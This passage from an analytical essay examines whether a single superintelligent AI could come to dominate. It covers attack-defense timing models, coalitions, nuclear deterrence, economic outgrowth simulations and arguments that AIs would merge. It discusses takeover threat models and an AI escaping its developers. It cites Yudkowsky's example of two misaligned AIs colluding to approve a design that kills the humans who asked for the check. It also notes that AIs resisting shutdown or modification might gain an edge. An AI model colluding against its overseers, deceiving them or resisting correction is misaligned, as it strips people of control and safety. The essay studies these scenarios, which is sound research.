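Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate exact probabilities by assuming that the lag, attack time and defense time are each normally distributed. In one example, the average lag (L) is 15, the average attack time (A) is 30 and the average defense time (D) is 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. L + D − A then averages −12, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 (the square root of 9 + 9 + 1). The leader wins only if L + D − A is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3 percent.

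This result is sensitive to how much uncertainty the estimates include. If the standard deviation of the defence time is also 3, the leader's chance rises to about 1 percent. If the standard deviation of the attack time is 15, it rises to 22 percent, although the averages haven't changed. A narrow range is hard to justify for an attack without precedent, so probabilities close to 0 or 1 deserve little trust here.

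### Whether attack is faster than defense

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that defense takes longer than offense, at least if AIs fight mainly by breaking into each other's computers. They draw on research about the offense-defense balance, which usually means how much attackers and defenders must each invest to win.

In computer security, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side independently has the same chance of finding each one. If that chance is 1 percent, the attacker will know of about one unrepaired flaw on average. At 50 percent it will know of 25. At 99 percent the number falls back to about one, and at 99.9 percent to 0.1. More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025)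 adds that the later advantage goes only to defenders who invest, and many organizations don't. But a leader's main targets would be rival AI projects, which have strong reasons to invest and AIs that can do much of the work.

The pattern may not hold outside computing. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation between military technologies, and some, such as missiles, probably favor the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. It also predicts that AI will shift the balance between attack and defence in sometimes unpredictable ways, because both sides can use a tool that finds software flaws.

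The phrase "offense-defense balance" also has several meanings. It can refer to how tempting, damaging or difficult an attack is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether asking which side the balance favors is very useful. The Lag-Attack-Defense model requires an estimate of time, which evidence about cost or damage may not provide.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports 23 contests between AI systems, in which defenders repaired 54.3 percent of the flaws and attackers gained initial access 28.3 percent of the time. Under a stricter standard, which required defenders to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion, there was no significant difference between the sides. This is some evidence against an overwhelming advantage for attackers. It isn't strong evidence that the sides are evenly matched, because 23 contests could easily miss a moderate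 difference. The results also don't show what would happen if the attacker were much more capable than the defender.

AI attackers are also improving quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on a realistic simulated attack on a company. In eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on it to completing more than half. The agency added that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect, which would be a serious handicap for a leader that needed to surprise its rivals.

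If attack is much easier than defense, followers can benefit as well as the leader. A follower can disable the leader if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the time the leader needs to build a defense (L + A < D), provided the leader doesn't strike first. With a lag of one month, an attack time of one month and a defense time of six, whichever AI strikes first wins. A rival that survived the leader's attack would also find it easy to retaliate. Very strong attack capabilities might therefore make mutual destruction more likely, as well as domination by one AI.

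### When an attack is worth the risk

In the simple model, the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it weigh the risks. Let p be its estimate of the chance of success, W the value it places on winning, F the value of a failed attack, and N the value of not attacking. It attacks if

pW + (1 − p)F > N

which means that p has to be greater than (N − F)/(W − F). If winning is worth 100, holding back is worth 60 and failing is worth 0, the leader needs better than a 60 percent chance. If failing is worth 50, a 20 percent chance is enough. If failing is worth −100, it needs 80 percent.

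Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that, for the leader, winning would be far better than holding back, and failing only somewhat worse. They therefore expect it to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. This exception could be very broad, because a failed attempt to destroy another superintelligence or a nuclear-armed state might well provoke retaliation that the leader could not survive. The model also rules out bargaining, which might let the parties avoid war.

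An AI may not know whether it is ahead. Suppose it thinks an attack has a 90 percent chance of working if it leads and a 10 percent chance if it trails. If it thinks it is equally likely to be leading or trailing, its overall chance is 50 percent, which is too low to justify attacking in the first example above. It also has to worry that a rival that is secretly ahead will attack it, which makes defense more attractive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think multipolar outcomes are probably safer for people, therefore suggest keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' capabilities.

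This advice could backfire. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. States could also be quick to strike in a crisis if they feared the balance was about to shift. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that political scientists usually expect better information to reduce conflict, but they say it does so through bargaining, which their model leaves out.

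Both effects seem plausible, and uncertainty might discourage a cautious AI while provoking a frightened government. Which effect is stronger matters less to the question of dominance than it might appear, since even a disastrous war that starts because both sides overestimate their strength doesn't necessarily leave one of them in charge.

### Several rivals at once

If the leader has a 90 percent chance of defeating each rival and the contests are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 81 percent with two rivals, 59 percent with five, and 35 percent with ten. To have a 90 percent chance of defeating all five, it would need about a 98 percent chance against each.

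The leader's contests with its five rivals would probably not be independent. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of defeating each one. If all the rivals relied on the same software or hardware, one weakness might expose them all, and the chance of defeating all five could be as high as 90 percent. If the rivals were very different, a method that worked on one might fail on the next, and the chance of defeating all five could be as low as 50 percent. The chance against each rival might also fall below 90 percent, because the leader has to divide its resources and an attack on one rival warns the others.

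Rivals also differ in how far behind they are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each rival its own lag, attack time and defense time, so a distant follower may not make the leader's task much harder. A follower two weeks behind could matter more than ten that are two years behind. But more competitors make a close follower more likely, because they tend to fill the gaps between the leader and everyone else.

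### Coalitions against the leader

In these calculations the rivals defend themselves separately, but they could join forces. Any strategic AI in second or third place can see that a leader strong enough to defeat its rivals one at a time will eventually attack it. Players of strategy games often respond to this situation by suspending their quarrels and attacking whoever is ahead. A leader might be stronger than any other AI and still be weaker than half of them combined. If its growth slowed at any point, the others could contain it indefinitely.

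Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest formulas for making their model less all-or-nothing, and one of these formulas helps show how large a gap would overcome a coalition. It sets the leader's chance of winning at xᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ), where x and y are the computing power that each side spends on the conflict, and m is how much an advantage counts. The table below sets m to 2 and treats x and y more loosely as strength. The rivals are five equal AIs. The leader's advantages come from the growth calculation based on Chan and colleagues' figures, in which the follower is three months behind and both sides have equal computing power.

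| Month | Leader's strength compared with one rival | Chance against one rival | Chance against five united rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 times | 69% | 8% |
| 12 | 2.5 times | 86% | 20% |
| 17 | 10 times | 99% | 80% |
| 18 | 35 times | 99.9% | 98% |

The overall pattern is more informative than the exact percentages, which mean little because nobody knows the right value of m or whether the formula suits superintelligences. For at least the first year, a leader that would probably beat any one rival would probably lose to a coalition, but a coalition offers little protection against a leader 35 times as strong. Although defenders of the singleton argument are right that a large enough gap defeats any coalition, the gap stays moderate for a long time, and the others have more than a year to act before it becomes overwhelming.

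The table may still overstate the coalition's strength. It adds up the strength of the members, but five AIs that cannot solve a problem separately may not be able to solve it together. A reader who commented on *the polarity problem draft* expected more realistic models to favor the leader further, because the leader could use its information and resources in subtler ways than a single act of attack or defense. The leader could also strike before the coalition formed, or recruit some of its members. With an advantage of 2.5 and one ally, it would face four rivals at odds of 3.5 to 4, instead of five at 2.5 to 5.

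The coalition argument is therefore strongest if the leader's advantage grows slowly and in public, and if its rivals can trust each other long enough to stop it. The argument is weakest if the leader attacks suddenly and in secret.

### Why superior intelligence seldom wins wars quickly

Military history gives another reason to doubt that an attack would be fast. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues that an AI's better and faster decisions would bring real but limited gains. Weisiger observes that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. In an extreme case, the children's game of matching pennies, a genius wins only half the time against someone who chooses by tossing a coin.

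Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was among the most successful deceptions of the last century, but it was also a big gamble. If the French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. In Weisiger's view, an AI might find the gamble with the best odds and still lose. Similarly, it could find the most efficient way through a well-prepared defense and still need a great deal of resources to get through.

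Speed has limits too. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting. Any system that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other's main target, so an army has to keep replacing its equipment, and it can do so only as fast as factories can produce more. Weisiger thinks AI is most likely to outperform people in cyberattacks. But Russia has not disabled Ukraine with cyberattacks, despite having every reason to use its full abilities, and an AI has no reliable way to reach critical systems that are physically separated from outside networks.

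These are reasons to expect a long attack time in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. A plan that takes an AI an hour to devise may take years to carry out if it depends on factories, supplies and control of territory. A lead of a few months would then be too short, unless defense was just as slow.

The argument is weaker when the gap between the two sides is much larger. Tossing a coin protects a player only while both sides have the same options, and a superintelligence might add new ones by inventing technologies that its opponents don't understand. Weisiger says that AI would widen the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones, and considers the Iraq War a warning to any country that would fight an elite opponent without being ready for modern battle. But he is mostly discussing human governments that use AI against other modern states, so it is hard to say how much of this applies to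 an AI with weapons decades ahead of everyone else's. Such an AI would still have to build those weapons before its rivals stopped it.

### Nuclear weapons and the time to respond

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle, because a losing state can still use them to do intolerable damage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, similarly argues that the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" unless AI disrupts nuclear deterrence.

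An attacker would have to destroy or block almost every nuclear weapon. If a state has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance that at least one survives is 63 percent, assuming the outcomes are independent. A single breakthrough that made all of them visible would lower that chance. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry about AI that could find submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Amadori and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would give a decisive advantage even against nuclear deterrents. No such AI exists yet, so both sides rely on judgments about what is technically possible.

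Deterrence may also work differently on an AI. The threat of losing a city restrains a government that cares about its people, but an AI might care only about its own hardware, power supply and copies, which it could disperse or replace. A nuclear war would probably still be a disaster for an AI that depended on ordinary power stations and chip factories. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage cautions that AI systems may not be deterred from escalation in the same way as humans.

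Rivals could also act before the leader is ready. Brundage expects that a state could feel overwhelming pressure to strike first if it believed another was close to an AI that could neutralize its nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that rivals could steal the leader's model, sabotage its work or bomb its data centers. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 can withstand the most determined operations by the best-resourced states. The Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out these early attacks because nobody in it can act before an AI's takeoff is complete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI could make theft and sabotage much harder, and that nobody yet knows whether it will favor attackers or defenders in cyberspace.

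They also consider the reply that an intelligence explosion would quickly create a gap too large for any of this to matter. They answer that such rapid progress would make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would not have a decisive strategic advantage. This is a good objection to the prediction that one country will dominate, but it does not show that the AI itself would not. An AI that had escaped its developers might be harder to deter or bomb than a government.

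Whether rivals respond in time depends partly on what they can see. Brundage notes that companies and countries can make informed estimates of how much computing power others have. It is much harder to tell what they are using it for. A rival might therefore know for years that a leader was capable of an intelligence explosion without knowing that one had begun.

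## Whether a leader could outgrow everyone else: economic models

If a leader's economy grew much faster than its rivals' for long enough, the rivals could become too small to resist it. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without acting aggressively or breaking international norms. He deliberately leaves out the chance that other countries would use force to stop it.

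### Why a larger economy might pull away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grow at the same constant rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work people do. A country could then spend its output on building more workers, who would produce still more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

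His formula for this kind of growth is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y(t) is output after t years, Y₀ is output at the start, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so this is the general growth equation with an exponent of 2. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start with outputs of 1 and 0.8. The first initially grows by 1 percent a year and the second by 0.8 percent.

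| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

The lead stays at 25 years throughout, just as the lead in Bostrom's takeoff example stays constant. A country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead if both grow by 3 percent a year. If growth accelerated until output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times as large as its rival's. Davidson thinks output might double in weeks with the most advanced technology.

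Because its exponent is above 1, this growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date, here year 100. The ratio hardly changes in the first 50 years, and most of the divergence comes just before year 100.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The formula treats each country as if it grew on its own, but countries trade, so Davidson argues that it should be applied to groups of trading partners. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded with each other, they would form an economy three times as large, and under the formula their output would become infinite by the time American output had grown by half. A country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output.

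This refutes the simplest version of the argument, in which the largest country always wins. It also gives the followers an advantage they lack in a war, because companies trade for profit, while a military coalition needs governments to trust each other and accept great risks.

Davidson still thinks the leading country in AI could plausibly produce more than half of world output. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold as it industrialized. If the ratio of American to foreign output rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 70 percent of the total. The United States and its allies already produce just over half.

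His second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that had produced 60 percent of the world's output would still produce 60 percent of what was left. It could use that position to negotiate favorable terms of trade, or separate its economy from the others gradually. If output was doubling every year or faster, the loss might not last long.

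This objection is stronger than he thinks, because the damage might not be equal. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while everyone else's fell only from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority. Growth also depends on output in the formula, so the leader's threefold fall would make its growth three times slower until its economy recovered, giving the others more time to catch up. The leader may therefore need much more than half of world output if it depends on the others more than they depend on it.

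### Whether others could copy the leader

Davidson gives the most weight to diffusion, the spread of technology from a leader to its followers. A leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can buy, steal, reverse-engineer or imitate them. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technologies. AI developers also learn from each other's products and announcements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if scaling up AI brings diminishing returns, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it.

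Trade would make copying hard to prevent. Davidson expects American AI to be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American company might sell its AI's advice to a German manufacturer, which would use it to build advanced robots in Germany. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed to sell the advice, the German manufacturer might keep most of the profit.

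A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to ban many such sales. Each sale benefits the buyer and the seller and raises the leading country's output, but it also helps other countries learn to make the technology themselves. A company has no reason to count that against the sale. Davidson therefore thinks the leader needs both more than half of world output and a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He mentions two groups that might make the effort: a small faction that had seized power and used obedient AIs to run the government, and an American-led bloc that extended today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

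A simple model helps explain how much protection copying gives a follower. The economist Li Gan studies a possible pause in AI development, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats a follower's progress as the sum of its own research and diffusion from the leader:

follower's progress = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Those two assumptions imply that δ is about 11 percent and that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down. These numbers describe a scenario and are not measurements of any real country.

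If the leader keeps advancing, diffusion limits its advantage without removing it. Suppose the leader advances by 10 units a month, the follower's own research adds 4, and diffusion closes 10 percent of the gap each month. The gap settles at 60 units, where the follower gains 6 units a month from copying and so keeps pace with the leader, six months behind. The follower never catches up as long as it does less research than the leader.

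### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo disagrees that blocking diffusion would take great effort. He argues that people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If China were making progress a hundred times as fast as normal, foreign engineers might still need months to take apart a new Chinese product and reproduce it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expects leaks to become rarer, because AIs would replace the employees who now know a company's secrets. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it began an intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, before anyone else, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

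The model above illustrates his point. Suppose both sides' research becomes ten times as fast but copying doesn't speed up. The gap then grows from 60 units to about 200 in three months, and eventually to 600. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stays at 60 units, which the leader now covers in about 18 days. So faster research can make the follower's position much worse or much better, depending on whether copying also speeds up.

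Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor did. Kokotajlo was imagining a period in which only the leader had superintelligence, and Davidson agreed that a six-month lead in an explosion like the one in *AI 2027* might make copying too slow. But Davidson expects software improvements to run out years before industrial growth does. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's before most of the new factories and robots were built. Kokotajlo thinks the two stages would overlap, and that the leader would have more than half of the useful economy by the time its rivals caught up in AI.

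Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether industry can expand greatly while the lead lasts. Factories and power stations now take years to build, which favors Davidson. Robots that built more robots might expand industry much faster, but nobody has shown that they could double their numbers in a few months.

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff if it kept its discoveries secret. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If faster public research lets the rival gain 300 ideas a year, the project is less than four months ahead.

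He compares the projects to two cars that speed up on the same ramp, one three seconds after the other. If each relies on its own engine, the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides most of the acceleration for both, the delay shrinks. A leader that gets most of its ideas from public research will therefore struggle to keep its lead as progress accelerates.

This correction is compatible with his reply to Davidson, in which he assumes that the leader makes most of its progress itself and in secret. He still thinks one company might gain a decisive advantage in a takeoff lasting several years if it began with about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research. An ordinary company has a much smaller share of the research it relies on, so the correction makes dominance considerably less likely when research is widely spread.

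### Partners who might be next

Davidson's last objection is an economic version of Bostrom's point about conspirators. A trading bloc that had outgrown the rest of the world could later split, and the larger part could then outgrow the smaller. People who foresee this might refuse to join, even if joining would make them richer for a while.

Davidson thinks the objection could fail in several ways. Some people might accept the risk, as coup plotters do, and AI might help members of a bloc make binding promises not to split up. He finds two other replies more convincing. A bloc of democracies might share an ideology that no smaller group within it could use to justify excluding the rest, and a single country's government could stop half its economy from breaking away.

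These replies work better for one country than for an alliance. The American-led bloc produces only slightly more than half of world output, so it could lose its majority if one large member left. A single AI with unified goals would again avoid this problem.

### Seizing resources in space

A country could also increase its share by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more energy than everyone else combined.

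Davidson is unsure whether a country could take nearly everything in space unless it already dominated the Earth. If each country took resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the new resources and be no more dominant than before. It would get more only if arriving first brought a large advantage, or if other countries let it go ahead, perhaps because it had convinced them it would respect their independence.

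Space could also make a temporary lead last, even if countries claim shares of it in proportion to their output. Technological progress will presumably reach a limit at some point, and the followers will then catch up. But a leader that had 90 percent of world output before then could claim 90 percent of the solar system, and it would still have nine times the others' combined resources once their technology was equally good. This argument supports the premise that control would last, but it doesn't explain how the leader got so far ahead. It also depends on the others respecting the leader's claims once they have the technology to challenge them.

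### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

In Davidson's formula, a larger economy grows faster simply because it is larger. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, instead models how advantages in different areas strengthen each other. By Sytsma's definition, a leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time.

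The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in technology, hardware and deployment, which is how widely an economy uses AI. Better technology encourages deployment, and deployment produces data and experience that improve the technology. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, matters when investment responds slowly.

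Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, and as long as both sides have enough hardware, two equations describe the main feedback:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

Here x is the technology gap and z is the deployment gap. Both are logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between the blocs, for example from 3 to 9. β measures how much deployment improves technology, and ρ measures how much better technology increases deployment. λx and λz describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap tends to close, for example through copying, and a positive λx means better AI directly speeds up AI progress.

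If λx and λz are both negative, the lead still widens when

βρ > λxλz

Suppose both gaps would close at 20 percent a year by themselves, so that λxλz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.4, their product is 0.16, and the gaps eventually grow at 20 percent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the gaps shrink at 10 percent a year. So if using AI improves it quickly enough, a leader can pull away without recursive self-improvement, even while others copy its technology.

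A shortage of chips or electricity limits how much AI each side can deploy, but the leader may still pull further ahead. It can spend its extra income on hardware, deploy more AI, and learn from doing so. If investment responds quickly, this loop makes the lead grow when βμ > λx(λh + μ), again assuming that λx is negative. Here μ measures how strongly an income gap increases the hardware gap, and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself.

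### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with randomly chosen values for most of the model's parameters. The leader had an initial advantage for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. He paid particular attention to runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires its income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years.

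| Initial advantage | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The gap reached 100-fold in 2,024 runs, or about 51 percent. Another 28 percent were unstable and tended toward divergence, but the leader in those runs was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years. A longer initial advantage made an extreme gap more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

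These percentages depend on ranges that Sytsma had to assume, so they are not probabilities that a country will dominate the world. He says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent. The range chosen for λx matters most. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI progress reinforced itself in roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Of those, 1,942 (about 78 percent) reached the 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the rest (about 5 percent) did, and in 80 of them the main cause was reinvestment in hardware.

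Lowering the chance that λx is positive to 20 percent, with everything else unchanged, would cut the share of runs that reach the 100-fold gap from 51 percent to about 20 percent. To set the upper end of the range, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software would survive copying by others. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about something close to this fraction, so the model can't settle their dispute.

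The other ranges also favor divergence when hardware is plentiful. β and ρ each vary from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while λxλz can't exceed 0.108 when both are negative. The parameters also stay constant for all 20 years. According to Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 years without it. If self-improvement levels off after a few years, as Ord expects, many of those runs might end with a much smaller gap.

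The model is more useful for showing which feedbacks could make a lead last. It gives good reason to reject the common assumptions that copying always restores the balance and that only an intelligence explosion could make a lead permanent. However, permanent leads without an intelligence explosion were rare in the simulations, and both conclusions depend on the model's simplifications. For example, the model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labor, though Sytsma finds that relaxing this assumption would not necessarily prevent dominance.

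### When a follower could intervene

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. The first, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more infrastructure. The second, ecosystem containment, uses measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules to limit the spread of the leader's AI in other countries.

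In runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, the strongest version of denial prevented a 100-fold gap 93 percent of the time, and a medium version did so 68 percent of the time. With self-reinforcing progress, the strongest version succeeded only 12 percent of the time. Containment was much less effective, preventing 19 percent of the extreme gaps in runs without self-reinforcing progress and less than 1 percent in runs with it.

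Strong denial worked about a quarter of the time when progress was self-reinforcing and the follower began early enough, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap grew. Sytsma concludes that weak early action generally works better than strong late action, although an early delay had little effect on strong denial when progress was not self-reinforcing.

The poor results against self-reinforcing progress partly reflect how he modeled the policy. Even the strongest denial lowers λx by only 0.06, in a range that extends to 0.50, so in most cases progress still reinforces itself. Stopping the leader's training runs or cutting off most of its computing power could have a much larger effect. On the other hand, he assumes that the follower can carry out these policies, and a country with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to do so.

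### From a dominant economy to a dominant AI

Both models are mainly about countries or blocs, and a country that outgrew the world could contain many competing AI systems. RAND's model also assumes that AI remains under human control and reliably does what its operators want. Sytsma says that an economic advantage is not the same as coercive power. A 100-fold income gap in the model would therefore make people in one bloc far richer than people in another without implying that one AI rules both.

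Even among countries, wealth doesn't automatically bring control. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons keep the United States from dominating either. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, and replied that a large enough economic lead would probably bring technology that could eventually disarm a nuclear rival, but the growth formula can't show how long that would take.

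The economic scenario closest to domination by one AI is domination by one company, which might do all its work with copies of one system. Davidson thinks a company could outgrow the rest of the world, though he considers it unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before losing that monopoly. He estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and its monopoly lasted nine months, its capital would need to double every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

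Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reached human level. He later decided that the starting point should be after the burst of software progress, when the company's AI would be much more capable and monthly doublings more plausible. He still thinks the company probably would not outgrow everyone else. It would also need its government not to intervene while it acquired the industrial base of a great power.

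A company, or an AI that ran one, could refuse any sale that helped its competitors, while a country has to restrain thousands of businesses that profit from selling. A large country would therefore struggle to stop its technology from spreading, though it might plausibly reach half of world output. A single AI might keep its secrets well, but it would start with almost none of the world's factories.

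An AI might avoid this problem by taking control of a country that already had a large economy and the legal power to block exports. Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps underhand methods rather than by war, usually after its own AI had taken control of the company. But economic growth wouldn't have put the AI in charge, so this route depends on whether it could win that political struggle before other AIs, companies or officials stopped it.

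## Whether many superintelligent systems would merge or act as one

The attack and growth routes both require one AI to get well ahead of the rest. Evenly matched AIs could still become a single agent if they agreed to combine. A slow takeoff, which makes it less likely that one AI will get far ahead, would make such an agreement easier because many strong AIs would have time to negotiate.

### The argument that AIs would combine

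The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued since 2008 that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and employees pursue their own interests even when this harms the company. Dai thought AIs could largely avoid both sets of problems. Two AIs could build a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, and give it everything they owned. They would need to check its goals only once, while building it.

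Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) objected that merged AIs wouldn't need laws to keep the peace. It added that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so it would lack an important competitive advantage. This also limits the argument that AIs would merge, because a general merger would have to wait until the main AIs, or their owners, were willing to give up human control.

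In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He adds that sufficiently intelligent AIs "can probably behave as a single agent", even if people try to set them against each other. In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs a nanotechnology system, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the design for hidden dangers. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that will kill the humans who asked for the check.

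The two AIs in this story stay separate, each with its own goal and half of the universe. They act as one only towards people, but that would be enough to make the arrangement deadly. *A Common-Sense Case for Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying* considers Yudkowsky's more exotic mechanisms plausible but unnecessary for this kind of alliance. The argument for a singleton needs something close to a lasting merger, which is harder to achieve.

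### How two goals become one

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If the paperclip AI has the function U₁ and the staple AI has U₂, their successor could maximize

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If some factories are better at making paperclips and others at making staples, the successor will use each for what it does best. Two independent AIs might fail to arrange this because they disagreed about prices or didn't trust each other.

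An AI's weight in the successor's goals can differ from its share of the resources. Suppose each AI's utility is the square root of the share devoted to its product, so returns diminish. If w, the paperclip AI's weight, is 0.6, the successor devotes 69 percent of its resources to paperclips. But if utility is proportional to resources and both products are equally easy to make, the successor makes only paperclips whenever w is above 0.5. The staple AI would be unlikely to accept a 40 percent weight if that meant no staples. The parties could instead agree on fixed shares, or hold a lottery that gave the staple AI a 40 percent chance of getting all the resources.

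Utility also has no natural unit. Doubling every number in U₂ wouldn't change what the staple AI did by itself, but it would double the influence of staples in the sum. The parties therefore have to agree on a common scale before they can interpret the weights, and each would like a scale that favors its own goal.

Bargaining theory offers some ways to choose the terms. The best known, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose that without a deal the paperclip AI expects 48 percent of the world's resources and the staple AI 32 percent, with the other 20 percent lost in a conflict. If each values resources in direct proportion to their amount, Nash's rule divides that 20 percent equally, so they get 58 and 42 percent. Another reasonable rule divides everything in proportion to strength,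 which gives 60 and 40. The paperclip AI prefers the second rule and the staple AI the first, though they agree about all the facts. They could also disagree over many other splits, since any share for the paperclip AI between 48 and 68 percent would leave both better off than fighting.

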